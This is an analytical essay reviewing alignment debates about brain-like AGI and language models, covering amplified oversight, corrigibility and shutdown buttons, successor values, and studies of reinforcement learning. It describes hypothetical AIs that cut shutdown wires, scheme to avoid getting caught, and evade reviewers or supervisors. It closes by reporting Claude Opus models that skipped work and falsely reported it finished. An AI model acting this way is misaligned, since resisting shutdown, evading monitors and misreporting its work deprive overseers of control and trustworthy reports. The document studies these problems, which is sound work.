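One commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought Byrnes was blaming imitation for the failings of bad imitators. People in the box would invent writing and science, so a perfect imitation of them would too, and language models that achieved less would be imitating people poorly. A perfect imitation would need goals to make discoveries, as people do, but it would also have copied the social instincts that keep most people from being ruthless.

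Byrnes responds with the example of Joe, who spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. A language model can imitate Joe as he is before or after that month, but Byrnes thinks it can't imitate his learning in a way that would work for a subject missing from its training data. A model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who studied category theory for a month would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a field that nobody had invented yet.

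The commenter wondered whether good notes could make up for this, since intelligent adults who forgot everything after an hour might still invent things if they wrote obsessively. Byrnes doubts it. He imagines a line of workers who have never seen linear algebra, each replaced after an hour. However good the notes were, no worker would have time to understand them well enough to add anything.

In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, another commenter made a more technical case for notes. A language model passes each fragment through a fixed number of layers, and results from later layers can't flow back to earlier ones. Byrnes thinks there are too few layers to build up linear algebra from nothing. But every fragment the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so with L layers and T fragments its reasoning can run through L × T steps. The last layer's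 conclusions reach the first layer only through the choice of each fragment, though, which carries at most 15.6 bits if there are 50,000 possible fragments. The commenter thinks reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its early layers can easily use. Byrnes doesn't believe any text could explain eigenvectors well enough for that.

His evidence comes from watching language models in use. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and he reports that models do worse on private software whose complexities appear nowhere on the internet. Both observations fit his theory, but they also fit the commenter's milder view that models are bad at this for now. The commenter also suspects that models could automate AI research without inventing anything as deep as linear algebra, because they already know the fields involved. If so, an AI could become dangerous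 or useful without meeting the standard set by the box.

### Keeping the character while the AI learns

Others accept that the weights would have to change, but deny that good character would fade away. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* proposed that developers go on training the AI in good character for as long as it learns. The effect is easy to see if each century in the box adds as much training material as there was in pretraining, and developers reserve a tenth of the new material for character. (The numbers are invented.)

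| Centuries in the box | Pretraining's share of all material | Share of pretraining and character training together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 9 | 10% | 19% |
| 99 | 1% | 11% |

Pretraining's share falls towards zero, as Byrnes says, but the combined share never falls below a tenth. Whether a tenth is enough depends on how often good character conflicts with success. A little character training could achieve a lot if honest research usually worked best, but if cheating usually worked better, nine-tenths of the training material would reward it.

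The commenter also thinks an AI could check what it learned against the values it already had. People do this when they pursue a goal, notice that the result isn't what they cared about, and learn from the disappointment. Another commenter, who relied on similar mechanisms, put the chance of getting "nice AIs" above 50 percent, but was less confident about superintelligence. Byrnes thinks most people who expect continual learning to work out haven't said where the new training material would come from. These commenters offer at least part of an answer. But their plan works only if the AI keeps judging its own character soundly while everything else it knows changes, and nobody has tested that over anything like centuries.

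### AIs that supervise other AIs

Weaker AIs could also help keep stronger ones honest through *amplified oversight*, in which AIs that people trust supervise, test or reward a more capable AI. If that AI is trustworthy, it can help supervise the next one. A large team of weaker AIs with plenty of time might match the stronger AI's work, and could save effort by checking only a small sample of it. Byrnes gives three reasons in *Foom & Doom 2* for thinking this won't work on brain-like AGI.

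There may be no AI that is both trustworthy and useful as a supervisor. In 2025, Byrnes considered language models basically fine but not competent enough to make a big difference in that role. He doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy.

Supervision may also corrupt the supervisor. To judge the stronger AI's new ideas, the supervisor would have to learn them, and its own motives might then shift too.

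Finally, spot checks may save very little work. Suppose an AI has spent six months building up a company and has made 10,000 decisions, and a supervisor checks 0.1 percent of them, or ten. If the ten are spread across the project, judging the last one may require knowing nearly everything the AI has learned about the business by then. Byrnes concludes that checking a few decisions is hardly easier than redoing the whole project. The supervisor could instead follow the project from the start and learn along with the AI, but that would take far more work than spot checks are meant to, and it would expose the supervisor to the new ideas that might corrupt it.

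Byrnes conceded that the commenter's proposal to start with a trustworthy person answered the lack of a trusted AI. But each round of supervision would have to produce an AI reliable enough to supervise the next. If each round had an independent 95 percent chance of doing so, all ten rounds in a series of ten would succeed about 60 percent of the time. The person would also face the problem with spot checks as soon as the first AI began a long project of its own.

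Another reader expects developers to reward AIs partly on the verdicts of equally capable AIs, so that the checks improve as fast as the AIs do. This would recreate the pressure to seem trustworthy that, in this reader's view, made people decent. Byrnes replies that a sufficiently clever schemer can copy any strategy that works for a sincere agent, including being helpful whenever that is to its advantage. Such selection would at best favour neither, and would more probably favour the schemer. He thinks evolution produced sincere people because it couldn't build a direct drive to have many grandchildren, and because people don't plan well enough to make the most of such a drive. His reply assumes that the judges can't see what the AI is thinking, so it is much weaker if interpretability works.

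### Positions between the two

Seth Herd agrees with parts of both views. In *My research agenda and work* (2026), he gives a 50 to 90 percent chance that the first AI capable of taking over will be an improved language model. It would have lasting memory, better awareness of its own uncertainty and errors, and *executive function*, the ability to manage plans and trains of thought. He calls this "loosely brainlike" and accepts that AGI of Byrnes's kind could overtake it.

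Like Greenblatt, Herd expects developers to align this AI mostly with current methods, but he thinks those methods will give a different result once the AI has the new abilities. An AI that remembers and reflects can drift from its original goals or come to interpret them differently, so he wants researchers to treat stability as an aim in itself.

Some of the additions could help with alignment. Software built around a language model already keeps lists of plans and repeats the current goal to the model at intervals. It could also have a separate copy of the model review each plan before the AI carries it out, so that a bad plan would affect neither the world nor the AI's memories. Herd sees simple versions of this in existing coding tools, and he expects companies to pay for more because mistakes on long tasks are expensive. He warns that a highly intelligent model could probably get around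 the reviewer.

Herd seems unsure how far these methods would work. In one version of his profile, he writes that people can probably align such agents until they are about as autonomous and competent as a human, "but then it gets really dicey". In another version, he expects the methods to work even on agents more capable than people.

Herd also worries about people relying on language models to align later AIs. Even models that aren't scheming could do harm by producing an elaborate but careless plan and convincing people that it would work. This would be especially dangerous if the next AI was of the kind Byrnes describes. Herd therefore wants developers to make models better at noticing their own mistakes, though he admits that this would also make them more capable in other ways.

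## The view that the problem is harder still

Herd thinks methods much like today's can probably align AIs up to about human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect such methods to fail on any AI powerful enough to be dangerous. They agree with Byrnes that a superintelligence built with present knowledge would probably kill everyone, but they are more pessimistic about anyone solving the problem in time.

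Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. He has written that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His standard for success is also low. He would accept an AGI that carried out one world-changing task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

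### Why training might not produce the intended goal

In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may care about red barns, but it may instead like moving its arm in smooth patterns, seeing bright colours or getting approving looks from its owner. Most likely it has a mixture of such preferences that together happen to make it paint the barn. A much smarter AI with more options could satisfy the same preferences in ways that don't involve barns.

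This is another example of goal misgeneralization, like the robot that valued yellow signs. Byrnes thinks continual learning would correct many such errors, but Yudkowsky expects this correction to work much better for beliefs than for goals. A false belief leads to bad predictions, which reveal the error whatever the AI wants, but there is no such signal for a wrong goal if it agrees with the reward in every situation the AI has met. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will, which is the idea behind the sharp left turn.

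He also stresses that people must succeed on the first attempt that matters. They can experiment on weaker AIs, but some problems may appear only once an AI is able to defeat its makers. Without better evidence, he guesses that about half of alignment problems first appear after AIs become capable of deliberate deception, when they could hide those problems. He therefore takes little comfort from a long record of fixing problems in weaker systems.

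### What evolution can show about AI

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is human evolution, the only known case of an optimization process producing general intelligence. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving descendants, but most people don't want as many children as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm and egg banks gave people a chance to have hundreds of offspring, and few rushed to take it.

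They also polled more than 1,500 people online about whether they would pay a "shady superbeing" one dollar to arrange for a million children to be born, each with one of the respondent's chromosomes. About 49 percent refused. When the price rose to $10,000, only 30 percent accepted. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* equates the offer with about 21,700 children, by dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes a person has. But a child inherits only 23 from each parent, so the correct figure is about 43,500. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the results too seriously, because Yudkowsky's followers aren't typical and some may just have distrusted the superbeing.

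In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes two steps between natural selection and human behaviour. Evolution shaped innate drives, such as hunger and the sex drive, and those drives then shaped what each person came to want. He thinks Yudkowsky expects both steps for AGI, but Byrnes himself expects only the second, because programmers will write the innate drives as a reward function.

For the warehouse robot, the extra step would mean that its programmers generate thousands of robots with random reward functions, let each robot learn for a year, and copy the ones that made the most deliveries. The winning reward function might reward charging, or the noise of a conveyor belt that happened to run near the delivery point. Each robot's critic would then learn its own approximation of that reward. If the programmers write the reward function directly, they at least know what it is, and only the critic's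 approximation can differ from it without their knowledge.

Byrnes says one step is "probably better than two", or at least different. But he also thinks nobody knows what to write in the reward function, so having only one step doesn't solve the problem. Evolution had an advantage because it could test innate drives on enormous numbers of whole lives, whereas programmers will have far fewer chances to see how a reward function turns out over years of learning.

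Pope rejects the comparison more broadly in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, and Paul Christiano has suggested that animal breeding is a better one, since developers can deliberately choose what to select for. He thinks that if people had bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, those humans would probably have stayed friendly and correctable across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of them kept running the breeding programme, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond present human abilities.

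A member of MIRI's staff replied that tigers are hard for deer to see but bright orange to humans, because they evolved to hide from prey that have trouble telling orange from green. Developers might similarly produce an AI that behaves well in every respect they check and strangely in the others. A critic of this reply pointed out that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, so whether the simplest rule that fits the training data is safe matters more than how many strange rules also fit. For brain-like AGI with a behaviorist reward function, Byrnes has argued that "don't get caught" fits the rewards better than "don't lie", so a bias toward simple rules would not be enough to make it safe.

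Yudkowsky and Soares give another reason to expect less from AI than from people. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they argue that evolution had to build a whole brain from a genome too small to hold complete instructions for lying. Looking like a good friend helped people survive, and genes that made people real friends were a simple way to make them look like good ones. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts every number in the network directly, so it has less need of such shortcuts.

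This applies best to language models. In a brain-like AGI, a short piece of code, the reward function, would again shape a much larger learned mind. But its programmers, unlike evolution, would have to choose code that makes the AGI truly friendly, and they could just as easily choose code that makes it good at lying.

### Caring about the end result and caring about the way there

Byrnes also disagrees with Yudkowsky about what a superintelligence could stably want. Byrnes thinks it might have preferences about what happens along the way, as well as consequentialist preferences about how the world ends up.

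In the comments on his post, Byrnes describes an AI that wants a certain person to end up with power. Its best plan might be to lock the person somewhere safe, seize as much power as possible, and hand it over later. An AI that wants the person to hold power the whole time would have to leave them in charge, and would presumably let them correct it.

Suppose the person has 5 units of power now and will have the same every year if the AI leaves them alone. If it locks them up, they will have none for three years and 10 units every year after that. Over ten years, the AI's choice depends on what it counts.

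| What the AI cares about | Leave the person alone | Lock them up first |
|---|---|---|
| Power in the final year | 5 | 10 |
| Total power over ten years | 50 | 70 |
| Power in the worst year | 5 | 0 |

An AI that counts only the final year locks the person up. So does one that adds up all the years, because the later gain outweighs the early loss once the plan runs for more than six years. Only the AI that counts only the worst year leaves them alone. A preference that covers the whole period therefore isn't automatically safer than one about the end. Byrnes uses the example to illustrate the distinction, not to propose a goal for real AIs.

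He expects any superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences, because wanting a result is the best way to achieve something ambitious. He thinks it could have other kinds of preferences too, as a person can want to finish a project and also want to be a good friend while working on it.

### The shutdown button

Much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about such mixtures comes from work on a simpler problem. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) looked for a utility function (a formula that scores outcomes) that would make an AI shut down safely when someone presses a button, which is one simple part of being corrigible. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty with an AI that has one utility function, U1, until the button replaces it with another, U2. While the AI runs on U1, it rates the switch as a loss, so it will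 try to stop people pressing the button. If it can edit its own code, it will delete the part that makes the switch.

A robot that values only deliveries shows why adjusting the numbers is difficult. Suppose it expects to make 1,000 more deliveries unless someone presses the button, and there is a 30 percent chance that someone will. If it leaves the button alone, it expects to make 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 deliveries. Cutting the wire takes as long as 10 deliveries, but the robot can then expect to make the other 990, so it cuts the wire.

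The designers could reward the robot for being shut down. If the reward is worth 500 deliveries, leaving the button alone is worth 700 + 0.3 × 500 = 850, and the robot still cuts the wire. If the reward is worth 2,000, the robot prefers being shut down to working and has a reason to get someone to press the button. A reward of exactly 1,000 makes it indifferent. It then leaves the wire alone, but it also has no reason to repair the wire if it breaks, or to put a button in the next robot it builds.

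Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that would neither prevent nor provoke its own shutdown, and would pass this behaviour on to any system it created. None of the proposals they examined had been shown to do all of this. Yudkowsky has since compared training a capable AI to be corrigible with training a system that understands arithmetic to treat 222 + 222 as 555. The system might give that answer on the training examples, but the answer conflicts with everything else it knows about arithmetic.

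The failure to find a formula in 2015 is weaker evidence than the comparison suggests. It shows that the obvious formulas don't work, particularly for an agent with a single goal about results. Byrnes thinks that arguments that use utility functions to predict danger often assume such a goal. An agent that wanted people to stay in control throughout would have a reason to keep the button working.

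### Whether other preferences would survive

Byrnes considers three reasons why an AI with mixed preferences might lose out to one that cares only about results, or turn into one.

Competition between AIs is one of them, because an AI that accepts limits on how it acts might lose to a rival that accepts none. Byrnes expects a single superintelligence to become powerful enough to stop any other from appearing, and he thinks it could do this without caring only about results. He is confident that an AI comparable to a million sped-up, telepathic copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, who had ordinary human scruples, could permanently prevent any rival from appearing. This answer depends on one AI getting far ahead. If several AIs of similar strength competed for years, the ones with fewer scruples might well gain an advantage.

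Competition could also happen within one AI, if its desires about results overpowered its other preferences as it reflected on them. Byrnes is a little uncertain, but thinks this argument is probably wrong, or at least overstated. He complains that people talk about "optimization pressure" as if it were a force acting on the AI from outside. An AI optimizes only what it wants to, by methods it is willing to use. It also doesn't have to treat its other preferences as annoying rules. For example, someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses all their intelligence to be one, not to look for excuses.

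The reason that worries him most is that training favours whatever earns the highest reward, which in the limit is an AI that pursues reward by any available means. Byrnes accepts that this is "real and scary" for brain-like AGI, because programmers normally use behaviorist rewards. Since he thinks human kindness comes from a non-behaviorist reward function, he expects that a solution probably exists among reward functions of that kind. That is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't answer the training argument until someone finds it.

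### Whether an AI would pass its scruples on

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher who had commented on a draft of the post, defended a version of the argument from reflection. He argued that an AI that wants more people to be alive will build successors that want the same, because they will help it get what it wants, but an AI that merely dislikes committing murder itself has no such reason to build a successor that dislikes murder. He thinks preferences like this need extra mechanisms to survive, and that the same problem arises when an AI modifies itself.

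Suppose an AI can do its job honestly for a benefit of 50, or by lying for a benefit of 90. Its dislike of lying subtracts 100 from the benefit of lying.

| Plan | Score if only its own lies count | Score if its successor's lies count too |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job honestly | 50 | 50 |
| Lie | −10 | −10 |
| Build a successor that lies | 90 | −10 |

If an AI's rule against lying covers only its own lies, the AI builds another system to lie for it. Gillen thinks even an AI that eagerly respects a rule will find such plans, because it is looking for ways to satisfy all its preferences at once. The plans would seem to it like clever solutions rather than loopholes. He compares the rule to disgust at picking up insects. Someone who feels that disgust may be happy to have another person or a machine pick them up.

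Byrnes replied that people have a notion of responsibility that covers what they build. Someone who makes a robot to murder a friend has been a bad friend, even though the robot does the killing. He admitted that this notion might also have loopholes, or that an AI might stop finding it coherent after enough thought. Gillen agreed that preferences of this kind could be fairly stable, but said that the versions with fewer loopholes look more like goals about results. If the AI in the table counted lies told by anyone, for example, it would have a reason to control anyone who might lie.

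Ryan Greenblatt objected to the analogy to disgust. He asked Gillen to imagine an AI that deeply values integrity and loyalty. Its developers ask it to build a successor with the same values, make sure the successor keeps them as it becomes more capable, and tell them if it isn't going to try. Greenblatt thinks an AI with real integrity would do as they ask, or at least admit that it wouldn't. He himself would pass on to a successor all the principles he endorses on reflection, and he finds it bizarre not to, since a person's future self is also a kind of successor.

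Gillen accepted this for an AI that already has all these values in a robust form. But he objected that nobody knows how to build such values to stay robust as the AI gets smarter, corrects its own biases and discovers new options. He also doubted that human honesty is simply a rule. His own honesty consists largely of asking whether the other person will end up better off by their own standards, with a few rules to catch plans he might be rationalizing.

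Greenblatt thinks developers could test for integrity as long as the AI isn't scheming. If it behaves badly in tests, they can try again, and if it behaves well, they have probably got roughly what they wanted. He still thinks there is a substantial chance of catastrophe. Another commenter asked why he expects an AI's principles to stay stable as it learns and thinks, when human principles often don't, and the thread contains no detailed answer.

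Greenblatt makes a good case that integrity, once an AI really has it, would be more self-preserving than disgust is. But Byrnes argues that a behaviorist reward tends to produce scheming in brain-like AGI, which would make Greenblatt's tests unreliable. Gillen's objection is therefore more pressing, because the AI has to acquire the values before it can pass them on.

### What Yudkowsky actually holds

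Gillen also complained that Byrnes had misrepresented Yudkowsky. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes wrote that Yudkowsky seems to expect superintelligences to care only about future results, at least as a strong default. Gillen found nothing in the texts Byrnes linked to support this. He said nobody he knows thinks rational agents must care only about the distant future, since people sometimes spend money on theme parks.

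Byrnes pointed to an essay in which Yudkowsky argues that sensible decisions can be described by a utility function. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so Byrnes thought the essay must be assuming that utility depends on future results. Gillen answered that Yudkowsky usually states what the agent in each example cares about, and allows that someone may value the feelings they have while deciding. Another commenter said that Yudkowsky's utility functions cover the whole history of the world, including how the final outcome comes about.

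Byrnes was not convinced, but he added a note to the post saying that he might have misread Yudkowsky, and said he would stop making the claim. The original sentence is still in the post. His three answers remain useful replies to anyone who does hold the view.

The second commenter raised a more substantial difficulty. An exact formula for how an AI should trade its preferences about conduct against its goals might be very complicated, and training would then be unlikely to produce it. Without a formula, it is easy to imagine a different trade-off for each case and believe the AI would always choose well. Byrnes agreed that he hadn't written one down and might get stuck if he tried.

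### How exact an AI's values must be

Even if designers avoided building an AI that schemes against them, they would still have to decide what it should want. Yudkowsky describes two options. The first is to build an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and let it run the future without further input. He thinks human values are far too complicated for anyone to get this right on the first attempt. The second is to build a corrigible AI, which has less exact values but accepts correction. He thinks accepting correction conflicts with the way capable minds reason.

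Byrnes thinks the target is wider than this. If an AI can stably care about how it acts, it could gather power and then hand it to a person, an institution or some process that people trust. It might set up a "Long Reflection", a period in which people work out what future they want, and then accept whatever they decide. It would need to understand and respect the process, but not know the right answer in advance. Byrnes admits that handing over power could still end very badly, for example in a permanent dictatorship, though perhaps not in extinction.

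Another reason Byrnes thinks the target is less narrow is that he considers the "goodness of the future" partly incoherent. Yudkowsky's picture suggests that futures can be ranked on a definite scale, so that an AI with slightly wrong values could miss nearly everything of worth. If there is no exact scale, there is no single point that an AI has to hit.

An AI that defers to people would still need a few concepts to keep their meaning in strange situations. It would have to know what counts as a free decision, for instance, or it might persuade everyone to choose what it had already planned. Byrnes's doubts about "human flourishing" apply to "free decision" too. Deferring reduces how much the designers must specify, but it helps only if the AI still wants to defer once it can do otherwise.

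## What reinforcement learning has done to language models so far

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so the closest evidence on how reinforcement learning affects a capable system comes from language models. Byrnes makes two testable claims about them. He thinks reinforcement learning has added little to their abilities so far, because pretraining supplied nearly all of them and later training mostly selects among them. He also thinks the models become less decent as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

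In a footnote to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he supports the claim about ability with three papers that play down the role of RLVR, reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. One reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so earlier papers may soon be out of date.

### Whether the model could already solve the problem

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after RLVR. The model before reinforcement is the *base model*. The trained model does better on a single attempt, but it may only have become more likely to write an answer that the base model could already have written. Yue and colleagues therefore gave each model many attempts. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at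 least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An invented example with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256.

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 1% | 1% | 92% |
| After training | 60% | 0.01% | 30% | 51% |

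The trained model does far better than the original model when each gets one attempt, but worse when each gets 256, because it now almost never uses the approach that solved problem B.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 hard math problems and also tested it on 821 problems it had not trained on. The table shows the percentage solved.

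| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

With many attempts per problem, base models also overtook models trained with reinforcement learning in programming and visual reasoning, and at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. There were small exceptions. The model trained with one of the six algorithms compared scored about half a percentage point higher than the base model at 256 attempts, on both the training problems and new ones.

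The trained models mostly solved problems that the base models could also solve. In a competition with 30 mathematics problems, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one part of a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

With hundreds of attempts, a model may also reach the correct number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in one set of school-level problems. Each model had answered 25 of these questions correctly. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. Luck therefore can't explain much of the base model's success on that set.

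*Distillation*, which trains a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, did raise the whole pass@k curve well above the base model's. This fits Byrnes's view that language models get new abilities by imitation.

### Getting the same skill without the training

If reinforcement learning mostly selects answers that the base model can already produce, a better way of choosing among those answers should work nearly as well. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* without any training or reward. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled the results, which made likely answers much more likely.

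The calculation has to use the probabilities of complete answers. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. Ordinary sampling chooses the second opening 60 percent of the time, and raising the probabilities of the openings to the fourth power increases this to 84 percent. Raising the probabilities of the complete answers to the fourth power instead gives the first opening a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and the second 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162. The first opening is then chosen 61 percent of the time because it leads to the single most likely answer, even though the opening itself was less likely.

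No computer can list every possible answer, so the algorithm approximates this. It picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after that point, and keeps or rejects the new version based on the probability the base model assigns to each version. On mathematics problems, this requires generating about nine times as many word fragments as ordinary sampling. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the percentages of correct answers were as follows.

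| Test | Base model | Base model with the new sampling | After reinforcement on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 49.6 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Programming | 32.9 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Science | 27.8 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

The mathematics result is the most informative, because the reinforcement learning model was trained on mathematics and still scored less than four points higher than the new method. The programming comparisons are weaker evidence. In another small model, reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered the programming score from 21.3 to 13.4 percent, so the new method was compared with a weak baseline.

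In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they found a pattern of internal activity that makes the base model reason in that way when added to its own activity. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text. Wherever the trained model would have chosen a different word fragment, the trained model's internal activity determines which kind of reasoning to trigger in the base model.

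On a set of mathematics problems, one base model with 32 billion parameters solved 61.1 percent, its trained version solved 95.8 percent, and the hybrid solved 81.8 percent, recovering 60 percent of the gap. Across four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76 percent of the gap on three tests, even though the researchers intervened on only about 5 to 12 percent of word fragments. For four distilled models, the average was 11 percent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones.

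For the two larger models trained by reinforcement, the hybrid fell below these averages on the two harder tests, recovering only about half to 60 percent of the gap. The rest could be new skill, or old skill that the method failed to trigger. For a model that had learned to imitate written reasoning before its reinforcement, the hybrid recovered only about 20 percent, so the result for pure reinforcement may not apply to models with both kinds of training.

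### Evidence that reinforcement adds something

A model's pass@256 score can fall even when it has learned to solve new problems, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model could not solve in 256 attempts became solvable, while others became unsolvable. When the model learned only from problems on which all eight of its training attempts had failed, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Learning from problems it already solved more often could lower the score. On this account, the decline Yue and colleagues measured comes partly from training too long on problems the model can already solve.

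*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model can solve new problems by using old skills more reliably. The chance of completing a chain of reasoning is the product of the chances of getting each step right. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right 70 percent of the time. It completes the chain with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 percent, and would probably fail even with 256 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its reliability to 95 percent per step, it completes the chain about 36 percent of the time. It can then solve a problem that was out of its reach in practice, without having learned any new kind of step.

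This makes the distinction between adding ability and selecting it less clear. Byrnes can say that every step came from pretraining, but for someone who wants to know what the model can do, the increase from 0.08 to 36 percent matters more.

Reinforcement can strengthen only what the model sometimes does. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), without outside help in exploring, can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this limit by rewarding models for producing a line about a box of chocolates from the film *Forrest Gump*. A model that initially produced the line about 3.5 percent of the time made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller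 model that produced it about 0.5 percent of the time never learned it. A model first trained to avoid the line also failed to learn it, because it never produced the line and so never got a reward.

Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit, based on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions were needed to turn the model's output into the quotation. For a mathematics problem, they gave credit for each of five parts of the solution. They report that with such frequent and accurate rewards, a model can learn behaviour that its base model had almost no chance of producing.

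Designers can give partial credit for a quotation or a solution only if they already have it. This works for teaching known material but is harder for research, where nobody can list the parts of the answer in advance. Inaccurate partial credit can also teach the wrong behaviour, as when Randløv and Alstrøm's cycling agent learned to ride in circles instead of heading to its goal.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes work claiming that models can find genuinely new solutions if they get unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. The survey itself concludes that reinforcement learning mainly improves how models select answers to problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond the base model's abilities.

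### When the model can act and see what happens

Yue and colleagues suggested that models might go further if they could act repeatedly and respond to the results. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks like this, including writing code in several rounds and crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. This time the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew.

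The researchers doubted that this improvement came from better decisions at every step. They put a trained model and its base model in the same situations and scored their next moves. The trained model made the better move in only 46.8 percent of situations in the programming task and 42.8 percent in the lake-crossing task. Its advantage appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong move, the trained model made the better next move about two-thirds of the time. From these positions it finished 38.5 percent of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9 percent for the base model, and 51.3 percent of the lake crossings, compared with 38.6 percent.

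Zhu and colleagues also compared how likely the two models were to produce the same complete run of a task. On average, the trained model's successful runs were about e²²⁸ (roughly 10⁹⁹) times as likely under the trained model as under the base model. Byrnes said he would perhaps be confused by a result that the pretrained network had a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of reaching. The experiment doesn't meet that condition, despite the similar number, because the factor concerns one exact sequence of words and actions. The base model can reach the same result in many other ways, and it often completed the same kinds of task. The experiment does show how far many small changes can move a model over a long task.

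### How much of this applies to brain-like AGI

Yue and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has done more than select among existing behaviors in other settings. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games, started from scratch and kept improving with no obvious upper limit. Language offers vastly more possible actions than Go, so a network with random weights would almost never write anything that earned a reward. Pretraining solves this by supplying sensible attempts, but it also keeps the model close to them, because most departures are nonsense and get no reward.

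These results are therefore weak evidence about how capable a brain-like AGI could become. It would have no pretrained behavior to stay close to, and it would learn a world model and plan with it, which none of the language models in these experiments does in Byrnes's sense. If anything, the comparison with Go supports his view that the two kinds of system get their competence from different sources.

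Among language models, Byrnes's claim holds up best for small ones that answer a question in a single turn. It holds up less well for models that act over many turns, where reinforcement learning improved persistence and recovery from errors. Developers who want AIs to do long projects have good reason to train for both. All of these experiments used tasks that people already know how to solve. If a trained model found a theorem or method that its base model could not find in any practical number of attempts, that would be much stronger evidence against Byrnes's claim than a higher pass@k score.

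He expects language models to become ruthless if reinforcement learning takes them far beyond human data. Evidence that it adds ability would therefore not be reassuring on his view, and would make its effect on their behaviour more important.

### What the reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning can make a model worse at things the reward doesn't measure. In Zhu and colleagues' programming task, the reward depended only on the final result. It rose by 0.331 during training, while the average quality of the individual steps fell by 0.097. When the researchers allowed only a few turns, the trained model lost some of its advantage over the base model, and on some tasks it did worse. They worry about jobs such as moving money or changing a database, where an agent may not be able to undo a bad step and try again.

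More frequent feedback helped when it was accurate. On the frozen lake, a computer can calculate the exact value of every move, and rewarding moves by that value largely fixed the problem. In a test of how well models use software tools, no exact measure existed, and two methods that try to credit individual steps did about as badly as ordinary training when turns were few. Zhu and colleagues had more success when they varied the number of turns during training, which improved results across different turn limits and reduced the decline in the quality of steps.

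This experiment doesn't test Byrnes's claim about decency, because a careless move isn't dishonest. But designers face a similar difficulty with honesty. They can easily reward honesty where they can check it, but many of the tasks they most want AIs to do are hard to check.

### Cheating on work that is hard to check

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 handled long, difficult projects given to them by a researcher there. The models often skipped parts of a project and said they had finished, in reports with long lists of completed work, sometimes with check marks. In one case, when asked to reproduce a published paper's results and run some further tests, Opus 4.5 often left out substantial parts without saying so. The models tended to skip the parts where failure was most likely and hardest to check automatically.

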